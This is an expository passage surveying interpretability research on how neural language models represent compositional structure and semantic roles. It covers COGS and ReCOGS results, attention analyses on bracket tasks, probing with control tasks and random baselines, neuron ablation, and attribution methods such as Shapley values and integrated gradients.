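Solving COGS doesn't require the rules of its own grammar either, though COGS is far richer than a bracket language. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents a program for a variant of COGS with the same sentences and slightly different formulas. The program is written in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The grammar of COGS builds "the ball in the bottle on the table" by placing noun phrases inside noun phrases. The program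 instead matches sentences against 19 flat patterns, such as noun, "was", verb, "by", noun, and has some general handling for prepositional phrases and embedded clauses. When it looks for an agent, theme or recipient, it skips any noun that follows a preposition.

The program got all 3,000 ordinary test sentences right and every sentence in 20 of the 21 gap categories, including phrases nested 12 deep. Its only errors were in sentences with a modified subject, where it scored 92.2%. So a program can score perfectly on the ordinary test without the grammar's tree-building rules.

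The program shows only what a transformer could do, and trained transformers may work differently. Bruns used it to predict which errors a network would make if it worked with flat patterns and hadn't learned to skip nouns after prepositions. In "The girl beside the table ate a cake", such a network would take the table to be the agent, because "table" is the noun closest to the verb. Bruns trained ten small transformers and examined their errors on sentences with one verb and a modified agent before it. In 765 cases the only mistake was the choice of agent, and in 740 of those the network had chosen the noun nearest the verb.

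Bruns also predicted that modified recipients, as in "gave the girl beside the table a cake", would be just as hard. Average accuracy on them was 13%, though it varied widely between networks. These errors fit a flat rule well but don't prove that the networks use one, because a network that builds trees imperfectly could also tend to pick the nearest noun.

### One task, many attention patterns

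Researchers who know the task exactly can still misread a network by looking at only one part of it. Attention weights set how much each position in a transformer takes from earlier positions, and researchers have often interpreted them as showing the model's reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, using nested brackets of two types, at most four deep.

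The textbook way to process such a string is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. We would expect a transformer that worked this way to attend mainly to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers that predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of them did not show this pattern. Attention also differed greatly between networks that started from different random weights. The difference was 2.20 on a measure where purely random patterns differ by 2.85 on average.

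Their mathematical argument explains why there are so many solutions. Adding a matched pair such as "()" earlier in a string must not change which bracket has to close next. Let u(open) and u(close) be what the two brackets of a pair add to the output of the second attention layer, before it is rescaled. If we insert the pair n times, we add n × (u(open) + u(close)). Unless the sum in parentheses is zero, this term eventually swamps everything else, and the network loses track of which bracket is still open. So a network that is right for strings of every length must satisfy

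u(open) + u(close) = 0.

The proof assumes, among other things, that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. The condition hardly restricts the attention pattern, since even uniform attention, where each position attends equally to everything before it, can satisfy it. In "([]", the contributions of the two square brackets cancel and leave only the round bracket, from which the rest of the network can compute that the only closing bracket allowed next is ")". When Wen and colleagues forced attention to be uniform, networks still reached over 99% accuracy.

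Someone looking only at the attention weights of such a network would find no trace of nesting and might conclude that the network doesn't use structure. The result counts against methods that examine one component at a time, but it doesn't rule out analyzing the whole network.

The networks were accurate on short strings without having learned a general procedure for matching brackets. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Accuracy on long strings improved when the researchers added a training penalty that pushed the contributions of matched brackets to cancel.

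### When a wrong answer hides a right one

Low scores are also hard to interpret. To get a COGS sentence right, a network has to reproduce the formula symbol by symbol, so it can work out who did what and still fail. Wu, Manning and Potts rewrote the formulas and added training examples without changing the meanings that the networks had to learn. They then trained small LSTMs and transformers 20 times for each version. Three details turned out to matter a great deal:

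- **Redundant symbols.** COGS writes a variable as "x", an underscore and a number. In the training formulas, a comma is followed by "x" 44,846 times but by the most common name, Emma, only 4,279 times, which probably biased networks toward "x". When the researchers dropped "x" and the underscore, the transformer's accuracy rose from 62% to 81% on names that it had seen only as single words and now had to place as objects.
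- **Unfamiliar numbers.** Because the numbers are word positions and the test sentences with deeper nesting are longer than any in training, networks had to produce numbers they had never seen. The researchers joined training examples into longer ones, with no deeper nesting, and accuracy on deeply nested sentences rose from almost nothing to well above the best published results.
- **Numbers tied to objects.** Since only objects have modifiers in training, the variables of modified nouns always have fairly high numbers. Moving some objects to the front and adding filler words ("um") raised the transformer's accuracy on modified subjects from 0% to about 20%.

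In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues added sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" to the training data. Accuracy on modified subjects rose to 83% when the formulas marked "painting the spaceship" with the symbol already used for prepositional phrases, but only to 25% when they used a new symbol. Such a large effect from one symbol supports their argument. But the added sentences also contain modified subjects, which are much of what the test was meant to keep out of training.

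Their revised dataset, also called ReCOGS, includes the first three changes, replaces position numbers with random ones and accepts any formula with the right meaning. Parts of it are hard for both networks. On modified subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Both did better when the researchers restored the position numbers, so the networks had been relying on the match between a variable's number and its place in the sentence. The COGS format hid some of the networks' abilities and exaggerated others.

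Scores have risen since Kim and Linzen's transformer averaged 35% on the COGS gaps. Other researchers reached 81% by changing how a transformer encodes positions and how long it trains. The best network listed in *ReCOGS* reached 88%, though its developers had tuned it on samples from the gap categories. All the networks listed there still scored 0% on modified subjects. On the variant with position numbers, Bruns tested a small transformer and measured 88.6% overall and 19.7% on modified subjects. Adding one or two layers didn't help.

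These are small or older networks, so their scores are little guide to what current language models can do. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes COGS-QL, a variant with much simpler formulas for testing large language models with examples in a prompt. Scores on it aren't comparable with scores on the original, and simplifying a formula can change the task. Wu and colleagues show that an earlier simplification, which removed the variables, gave the same formula to a zebra that needs to walk and a zebra that needs another zebra to walk.

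### Networks whose computation is known

The surest way to know what a network computes is to choose the computation and set the weights to perform it. Hao did this by hand for LSTMs. A compiler called Tracr does it automatically by translating a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. If an interpretability method yields a different computation for one of these networks, that result is wrong.

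But compiled networks look very different from trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a compiled network's weights and internal values are zero and that its features never overlap. A method might succeed on a compiled network only because everything irrelevant is zero, or fail because it relies on properties that only trained networks have.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a middle way. They started from known circuits, where a circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a task, and trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow them. The training works like this:

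1. The researchers assign each step of the known program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head.
2. They run the program on one input but replace the value of one step with the value it would have for another input. They make the same replacement in the network. This is called an interchange intervention.
3. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the program's output after the replacement.
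4. The researchers also replace values in components that have no assigned step, and training penalizes any change in the output.
5. The network also has to give the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Step 4 was new. Without it, a network could give the right answers and its assigned components could respond correctly, even though other components also influenced the output. In that case, the supposedly known circuit was only part of the computation.

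Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of a network it can remove. An earlier comparison, partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. But the training may have affected the new result, because the networks had unusually small gradients, which could have put subnetwork probing and other gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

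The guarantee also has limits. When the researchers set components to zero instead of replacing their values, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct as a result, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. The known circuit identifies whole attention heads but does not show how information is arranged inside them. Each network is also very small and performs a single task.

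A correct role label can reveal little about the rule inside a network. One of the networks has to continue sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" with the name of the recipient, Anna. Its circuit finds the name that occurs twice and makes every other name more likely, without representing giving or receiving. A probe for the recipient could still succeed, because the recipient is always the name that occurs only once.

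### Interventions and rival explanations

Researchers can't specify the circuit of a model already trained on ordinary text, so they have to intervene on the model they have. A generated corpus gives them pairs of sentences that differ only in their semantic roles, and lets them predict what effect an intervention should have.

A model might read "The doctor followed the student" and be asked "Who followed?" If it uses certain internal values to identify the agent, replacing them with the corresponding values from its run on "The student followed the doctor" should change its answer from the doctor to the student. If the answer stays the same, the model probably doesn't rely on those values to answer, even if a probe can read the agent from them or a sparse autoencoder latent closely matches the role.

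A successful intervention doesn't identify the model's rule either, because several explanations may predict the same result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input is either 0 or 1. Two internal values, A and B, both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. To test an explanation, we switch off everything it leaves out. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the output perfectly. Choosing the smallest explanation still leaves both A alone and B alone as candidates.

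If we instead set A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. The explanation that includes only A fails the corresponding test on B, so only the explanation that includes both passes both tests.

We know in advance which values to change in this example, but researchers usually don't when they study a large network with many redundant pathways. Such redundancy is likely with English text because "was", the verb form and "by" can all signal a passive, and a model may well use more than one of them.

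### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons* turns the comparison with a randomized copy of the network into a statistical test to guard against similar errors in interpretability research.

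Researchers first choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and measure it on the trained network. They then repeat the whole analysis, including training the probe, on B random copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely match the trained one. The smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 copies and about 0.01 with 100.

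This comparison can change a conclusion. In the paper, probes trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Random copies can do well on this task because each word enters the network as its own vector, much of this information remains after the random layers, and the word alone often reveals its part of speech. Yao and Koller's role probe benefited from something similar, since it did well on many COGS categories even with random vectors.

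What researchers can conclude from randomizing a model's weights depends on which weights they randomize. If they randomize all of them, they test whether training made any difference. If they keep the trained word vectors and randomize only the layers above, they test whether those layers add anything. *The Dead Salmons* uses the second version for a probe that predicts the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained layers did add something.

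For semantic roles, the second version would be especially informative. A random transformer still receives the words and their positions, so its layers may retain enough information for a probe to combine noun order with the presence of "by". If the probe does as well on the random layers as on the trained ones, its success doesn't show that the trained layers work out roles. If it does better on the trained layers, they have added something useful, but not necessarily the grammar's rule, since a network that had learned to count brackets could easily pass such a test.

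## What do probes find when the roles are known?

A probe may mislabel a noun in a generated sentence because the model's vectors don't encode the role, because the probe can't extract it, or because the probe's training sentences didn't prepare it for the test. Errors in the answer key are rarely the cause. To tell the three explanations apart, researchers have to change one factor while keeping the others the same.

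### Setting up a role probe

Ettinger and colleagues trained a probe that takes as input a code for a noun, a code for a verb and the sentence's vector of 2,400 numbers. It should output "yes" if the noun is the agent of the verb and "no" otherwise, for noun-verb pairs that were not in its training items.

A linear probe, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, can't do this task. Its score for a noun n, a verb v and a sentence s has the form

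score = a·n + b·v + c·s + d.

If we ask about "student" instead of "professor" and keep the verb and the sentence the same, a linear probe's score changes by a·(student − professor) in every sentence. A linear probe that scores the professor higher in "The professor helped the student" therefore also does so in "The student helped the professor". Ettinger and colleagues used a small network with one hidden layer, which can combine its inputs. They avoided more complex classifiers because they were looking for information that is easy to extract. If only a complex classifier succeeds, it may be reconstructing the roles from other information in the vector.

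Because transformers produce a vector for every word, Yao and Koller could give their probe the vectors of two words, joined end to end. They trained it to predict whether the second word fills a role of the first and, if so, which one. Given "slept" and "Emma" from "Emma slept", it should label Emma as the agent. This probe doesn't have to find the two words inside a single sentence vector. But each vector contains a lot of information about the word itself, so the probe can more easily memorize which words tend to fill which roles.

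High accuracy on held-out sentences means that a classifier of this kind, trained on these examples, can work out the roles from the vectors, but the model may not have worked them out itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the vectors preserve everything about the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, the model stores only the words in order, and the probe works out the roles from those.

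### How much of the accuracy is the probe's own work?

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. "Run" might always have tag 12. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang then calculated

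selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested several probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, usual size | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with a hidden layer of the usual size learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The same kind of probe was also tested on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the syntax tree, and did slightly better on random rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%). Dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent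 memorization, did little to widen the gap between the part-of-speech probes' accuracy on real tags and on random ones.

Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors. Training the layers raised accuracy by less than one point, but selectivity differed more, at 26.0 for the first layer, 31.4 for the second, and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that succeeds there must rely more on information added by training.

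Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags from the first layer, 65% from the second and 76% from the untrained network. If the probe alone were responsible, it should have learned them equally well from any vectors, so its performance on the control task depends on the vectors too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. Its method trains a prompt that gets the language model itself to produce the label, and it reached 74.5% on random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it can't prove that the probe alone was responsible for a result.

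Random tags for words are also a poor control for roles in a balanced corpus. When every noun is the agent as often as the theme, memorizing one role per noun gives chance accuracy. Position and words like "by" are more dangerous shortcuts, and researchers can build a control around them instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in a different task. Its probes predict whether an internal state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will restore a correct answer, which happens more often with states from early in the reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they picked up more than position.

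For roles, we could shuffle the labels among nouns that have the same position in sentences with the same use of "by". In the toy grammar of doctors, lawyers and students, this would change nothing, because every first noun in a sentence with "by" is a theme. The control probe would do exactly as well as the real one, so selectivity would be zero. That would show that this corpus can't distinguish knowledge of roles from knowledge of position and the use of "by".

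### Good at negation, poor at roles

Ettinger and colleagues published their results in 2018, before transformers took over the field, and they are now mainly of historical interest. But the experiment is still a good example of how to make a low score informative. They trained a separate probe for each task. Guessing gives 50% on all three tasks in this table:

| Sentence vectors | Does the noun precede the verb? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
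|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 55.0% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| SDAE | 92.9% | 63.7% | 99.0% |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 93.2% | 62.3% | 96.6% |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 88.7% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| InferSent | 86.4% | 50.1% | 97.2% |

SDAE learned to restore a sentence from a damaged copy, Skip-Thought learned to predict the sentences before and after the current one, and InferSent learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 1,000 test items, the standard error of a score from random guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. InferSent scored 50.1% on roles, which is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. The other three sequence models scored 62–64%, which is clearly above chance, but the differences between them are too small to be meaningful.

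The negation scores make it less likely that the probe failed on roles because it was too weak or had too few examples, since it reached 97.2% on negation with the same InferSent vectors and the same amount of training data. Word order is a closer comparison, because that task also gives the probe a noun and a verb and requires it to relate them. The probe reached 86.4% there, so it was able to find both words in InferSent's vectors, and its failure on roles must have another cause.

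That cause could still be the difficulty of the task. The negation sentences contain two verbs and one "not", as in "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". Ettinger and colleagues inserted adverbs to separate "not" from its verb in some sentences, but they suspect that the models link "not" to the next verb. This would help explain why Skip-Thought did worse when half of its vector came from a network that read the sentence backward, and so processed the verb before the "not". No equally simple rule identifies roles across actives, passives and relative clauses.

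The results show that a probe of this size couldn't learn to identify agents from 4,000 examples of InferSent vectors. A larger training set might have given a higher score. The 63% for SDAE and Skip-Thought could mean that the vectors contain faint information about roles in every sentence, or that they contain a cue that works in some structures and fails in others. We can't tell which from an average.

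### Structure that the decoder doesn't use

Yao and Koller investigated why BART generalizes unevenly. BART has an encoder, which turns the sentence into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the output one symbol at a time. After training on COGS, it wrote the correct formula for 91% of test sentences in the 18 categories where familiar structures contain words in new positions, but it almost always failed when the structure itself was new. For "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", a similar model called T5 made the tray the theme of "screamed", although a tray is not something a person can scream.

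To find out whether the encoder loses the structure, Yao and Koller froze BART's encoder and trained a role probe on its vectors. They did this in two ways. One probe saw only the original COGS training sentences, which lack the new structures. The other also saw 60% of the sentences from the generalization set, so it had examples of every structure. They tested both on the same remaining sentences and counted a sentence as correct only if every label was right:

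| What produced the answer | Modified subject | Deeper nested clauses | Deeper nested prepositional phrases | 18 other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that had seen the new structures | 82% | 91% | 92% | 100% |
| Probe that had not seen them | 0% | 5% | 27% | 94% |
| BART's own decoder | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% |

(The decoder's scores come from the full generalization set.)

The vectors were identical for both probes and only the training sentences differed, yet accuracy on modified subjects went from 0% to 82%. Someone who had trained a probe only on the original sentences might have concluded that BART doesn't represent who did what in "The cake on the table burned". A probe may fail on a new structure because the probe itself doesn't generalize, even when the model represents the roles.

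Yao and Koller conclude that the encoder captures the structure but the decoder doesn't learn to use it. When they included the correct syntax tree in BART's input, the decoder still got 0% of the sentences with modified subjects right, and its overall accuracy rose only from 79% to 80%. They also tried asking questions in English instead, such as "What burned?" BART answered 99% of those about modified subjects correctly, but it could do this by copying everything before the verb.

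Another set of questions can't be answered by copying. In "Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked", the singular "was" shows that the plate was cooked, while "were" would show that the cakes were. BART answered only 14% of these questions correctly when the combination of singular and plural nouns was new.

The argument about the decoder has a gap. The probe used the encoder as it was after pretraining, but Yao and Koller trained all of BART, including the encoder, to write COGS formulas. This training may have changed the encoder's vectors and removed some of the structure. To settle the question, they would have to run the same probe on the encoder after this training.

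On the 18 categories without new structures, the role probe did almost as well with random vectors as with BART's. Yao and Koller trained a second probe, which labeled the phrases in the syntax tree. Its accuracy on these categories was 100% with BART's vectors but 16% with random ones, so this probe's success is better evidence that BART's vectors contain sentence structure.

### Matching and reversed roles

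Denning and colleagues compared whole sentence vectors without a probe, using cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions. In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" were closer to the version with reversed roles than to their own passives. But 117 students rated the passives as more similar to the originals than the reversed sentences were. They rated the passive about as similar to the original as a version with near-synonyms, "The attorney rescued the writer". In the models, the reversed sentence was closer to the original than the version with near-synonyms was, so shared words and structure mattered more than who saved whom.

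A layer's vectors may encode roles even when sentences with the same roles have low similarity. A few of the layer's hundreds or thousands of units could carry the information while the rest reflect words and syntax. Denning and colleagues designed their second experiment to find such units. For each layer, they subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and used a linear classifier on the difference to tell whether the two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. The sentences came from their 12 structures about giving, and they always tested the classifier on the two structures they had held out of training.

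Accuracy was above chance in many layers but mostly below 60%. In the best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, accuracy had a confidence interval of 59–67% but ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two structures were held out. The classifier had probably learned cues that worked for some structures and gave wrong answers on others.

These figures are harder to interpret than they look, because a linear classifier is badly suited to deciding whether two things are the same. Take two structures, X and Y, each with the man as the agent (1) or the woman as the agent (2). The pairs X1–Y1 and X2–Y2 have the same roles, and X1–Y2 and X2–Y1 have reversed roles. A linear score is a sum of one part that depends on the X sentence and one that depends on the Y sentence, so

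score(X1, Y1) + score(X2, Y2) = score(X1, Y2) + score(X2, Y1).

The classifier would need positive scores for both pairs on the left and negative scores for both on the right, which is impossible. It can get at most three of the four right, or 75%, even if a single unit perfectly records who the agent is. Some reported accuracies are higher, so either the order of the two sentences in a pair depended on their roles, which would have helped the classifier, or the classifier was not strictly linear. In both cases, it would be risky to treat 60% as a measure of how much the hidden units encode about roles. A probe that had to name the agent of a single sentence would be a more direct test.

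The evidence from attention heads is stronger. Denning and colleagues ran this analysis only on BERT, where every word can attend to every other word. They gave the classifier each head's attention weights between the agent, the recipient, the verb and the thing given. The best of the 144 heads reached 79% accuracy, which hardly changed with the number of syntactic differences between the two sentences.

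Denning and colleagues also examined this head's attention weights directly, without the classifier. The verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, and so did the noun for the thing given. This was true in most of the 12 structures, wherever the giver and recipient appeared in the sentence. The head therefore distinguishes agents from recipients in a way that word order and the presence of "by" can't easily explain. They left for future work the question of whether BERT uses this head to predict words.

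The paper compares the head's 79% with a human score of 70%, but the two numbers measure different things. The human score is the share of participants who rated sentences with the same roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles. Nobody asked these participants to identify the agent, and many who rated the sentences the other way could surely have identified it.

### Natural sentences with human answers

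*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) uses natural sentences instead. Its dataset, QA-SRL, expresses each role as a question whose answer people have marked in the sentence. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", "Who took a walk?" corresponds to the agent and "Where did someone take a walk?" to the location. The model receives the question and the sentence, and a linear layer on top of it predicts where the answer begins and ends. F1 measures how well the predicted words overlap with the correct answer, with 100% for a perfect match.

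Griffiths and Musolesi trained four small transformers on Wikipedia text and tested each size in three conditions. In the random condition, the transformer layers kept their random starting weights. In the frozen condition, the layers kept the weights they had learned from Wikipedia. In the fine-tuned condition, all weights could change during training on the questions.

| Parameters in the transformer layers | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
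|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| 3.2 million | 25.3% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| 18.9 million | 25.5% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 56.7 million | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

They summarize each row with the formula

E = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 fine-tuned − F1 random),

which gives the share of the total improvement over random layers that pretraining already provides. E falls from 0.60 in the smallest model to 0.47 in the largest. This doesn't mean that larger models learn less about roles from Wikipedia. The gain from pretraining rose from 12 to 19 points, but the further gain from fine-tuning rose faster, from 8 to 21 points.

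Even in the frozen condition, Griffiths and Musolesi let the vectors for the input words change while they trained the linear layer. They did this because a special marker separates the question from the sentence, and the models had never seen it used in this way. But changing the word vectors also gives the model a way to adapt to the task. To measure this effect, they repeated the experiment and let only the marker's vector change. The advantage of pretrained over random layers shrank to 2.7 points in the second-largest model and 3.6 in the largest. In the two smaller models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

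Most of the 12 to 19 points therefore depended on letting the word vectors adapt. Griffiths and Musolesi argue that adapted word vectors can't be the whole explanation, since the vector for "dog" is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog". This is a good argument for reversible sentences, but in most natural sentences the words make one answer far more plausible, as with the dog and its long walk. Word vectors that encoded what typically answers a "who" or a "where" question could raise F1 considerably without any information about sentence structure.

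As further evidence, they probed individual layers before any training on questions and reached an F1 of 10–26%. These probes had only 500 training examples, so we can't compare their scores with those in the table. The safest conclusion is that pretraining gives the two larger models some information that helps them find role fillers in natural text. The experiment can't show how much of that information concerns roles in sentences like "The chef was pushed by the painter", where only the syntax identifies the agent. Testing the same four models on a generated set of reversible sentences would show this.

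### When roles appear during training

Researchers who train their own models can also probe them during training. Griffiths and Musolesi probed their models after every fifth pass through the training data. F1 on the role questions mostly leveled off within the first 10 to 20 passes, although their largest model was still improving when training ended.

*TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) takes a similar approach with a generated corpus. Its generator, ABSynth, chooses a frame, such as an action with an agent, a patient and a location, and fills each role with an artificial word. A typical sentence is "noun139 transitive_verb8s noun40 preposition4 location2". A second paper, *TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), presents a toolkit based on this work, using a two-layer transformer trained on 50,000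 such sentences as its example. A probe's confidence in labeling agents and actions settled early, but its confidence for locations and destinations continued to fluctuate.

World knowledge can't reveal the role of an artificial word like noun139. But the generator draws the words for different roles from separate pools, so a probe that recognizes "location2" can label it correctly wherever it appears. Growing confidence may therefore partly reflect better recognition of words. As a check, Aljaafari and colleagues trained probes on networks with random weights, and the probes scored at or near chance. This is a little surprising, because random layers usually preserve enough information to identify words, as ELMo's untrained counterpart did. The result suggests that these probes couldn't easily identify words from the random layers, but training could have made the words easier to recognize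 as well as teaching the model their roles. A corpus in which the same words fill every role would separate these two effects.

### Removing the neurons that respond to agents

Probes can identify information that a model never uses, so Griffiths and Musolesi also tried removing the information. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguished agents from other roles. They set the weights of these neurons to zero in the pretrained model, fine-tuned the model on the questions and measured F1 on questions about agents. They did the same for neurons that responded to expressions of time.

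Removing the agent neurons lowered F1 on agents by 2.9 and 1.9 points in the two smaller models but raised it by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi suggest that these neurons become redundant in larger models and even interfere with the answer. Removing the time neurons lowered F1 on time expressions at every model size.

The 14.4-point gain is large but weakly supported, because it comes from a single training run, in which F1 on agents rose from about 10% to 24%. Before the removal, the same model had an overall F1 of only 5.4% on the questions used for this test, although the fully fine-tuned version had reached 65.8% on the whole validation set. With scores this low, chance differences between runs could have a large effect. The role labels are also less certain than the answers, because people marked the answers but a separate program, which also makes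 errors, decided which of them were agents.

Griffiths and Musolesi repeated the test on models that other researchers had trained, this time with five runs each and without retraining after the removal:

| Model | Parameters | Change in F1 on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −9.4 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 ± 1.1 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
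| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 ± 1.5 |

Removing random neurons had almost no effect. In both families, the agent neurons matter in the smallest model and hardly matter in the largest, which is reasonable support for the claim that they matter less as models grow. The +0.5 is well within the margin of error, so it is no sign that removing them helps, and the only evidence for a benefit comes from the single runs.

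Part of this trend could come from the method. Griffiths and Musolesi selected at most 20 neurons per layer, whatever the size of the model. Twenty neurons are about 4% of the 512 in a layer of their smallest model, but less than 1% of the 3,072 in a layer of their largest. Removing a smaller share would do less damage. This can't fully explain the trend, because removing time neurons hurt the larger GPT-2 more than the smaller one. To compare models fairly, they would have to remove the same proportion of neurons from each.

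Minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature under study, give researchers more control over what they remove or trace. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas used such pairs to look for the connections in language models that carry semantic roles. They report that 28 components account for 89–92% of the effect, and that between 24% and 51% of the components recur in models of other sizes. They also report that these circuits develop gradually during training, without the sudden transitions their earlier work found in small models trained on ABSynth.

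This seems to conflict with Griffiths and Musolesi, who found roles spread over more components as models grew. In the larger GPT-2, it took about 21 of the 48 attention and feed-forward layers to account for 80% of the effect on agents. But Griffiths and Musolesi counted whole layers, which they switched off, whereas Aljaafari and colleagues counted individual connections, which they scored with an attribution method. The percentages from Aljaafari and colleagues are therefore only as reliable as those scores.

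## Can attribution methods recover the rules of a known grammar?

Attribution methods give every word a score, and these scores can look like an explanation even when they aren't one. To check them, researchers need a task where they know which parts of the input matter. The main tests of this kind use brackets, short strings of letters, and marker words planted in ordinary text. They don't use semantic roles, so they can show which methods fail on simple rules, but not which methods would identify the doer of an action.

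### How the scores are calculated

Take a network that outputs 1 if a string contains an "a" somewhere before a "b", and 0 otherwise. For "aab" it outputs 1. The simplest attribution method, occlusion, removes one letter at a time and measures how much the output drops:

φᵢ = v(all letters) − v(all letters except i)

Here v is the network's output when only the listed letters are present and a baseline input replaces the rest. Removing "b" lowers the output to 0, so "b" scores 1. Removing either "a" changes nothing because the other remains, so both score 0. These scores correctly describe the effect of removing a single letter, but a reader could easily conclude from them that the network ignores "a".

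Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this problem. They add the letters one at a time in every possible order and average the change that each letter makes:

φᵢ = Σ_S (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S and i) − v(S))

In this formula, n is the number of letters and S runs over all sets of letters that don't include i. The letters of "aab" can arrive in six orders. In four of them, "b" arrives after at least one "a" and switches the output to 1. Each "a" does so in only one order, when "b" comes first and that "a" comes second. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for "b" and 1/6 for each "a". *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) explains that Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything removed. The number of sets doubles with every added letter, so exact values are practical only for short inputs.

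Gradient-based methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the vector that represents a letter. Saliency uses this gradient directly, and gradient × input multiplies it by the vector. Both can fail when the output has leveled off. Suppose the output rises with an input value x at a slope of 2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there. At x = 1 the gradient is zero, so both methods give a score of zero even though the output depends on x. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at m points on a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x:

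IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average gradient and the score are both 1.

Grammatical rules usually concern combinations of words, and a separate score for each word can't express them. Interaction methods therefore score pairs:

I(i, j | S) = v(S, i, j) − v(S, i) − v(S, j) + v(S)

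For one "a" and the "b" with no other letters present, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because neither has an effect without the other. For the two "a"s with "b" present, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either can replace the other. The Shapley interaction index averages these values over all sets S and gives 1/2 for each "a" with "b" and −1/2 for the two "a"s. The Shapley–Taylor index is a variant with different weights.

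Other methods require less computation. Group ablation removes both letters together and measures the change, while Archipelago keeps the pair and removes everything else. The Hessian measures how the gradient for one letter depends on another letter, and Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice.

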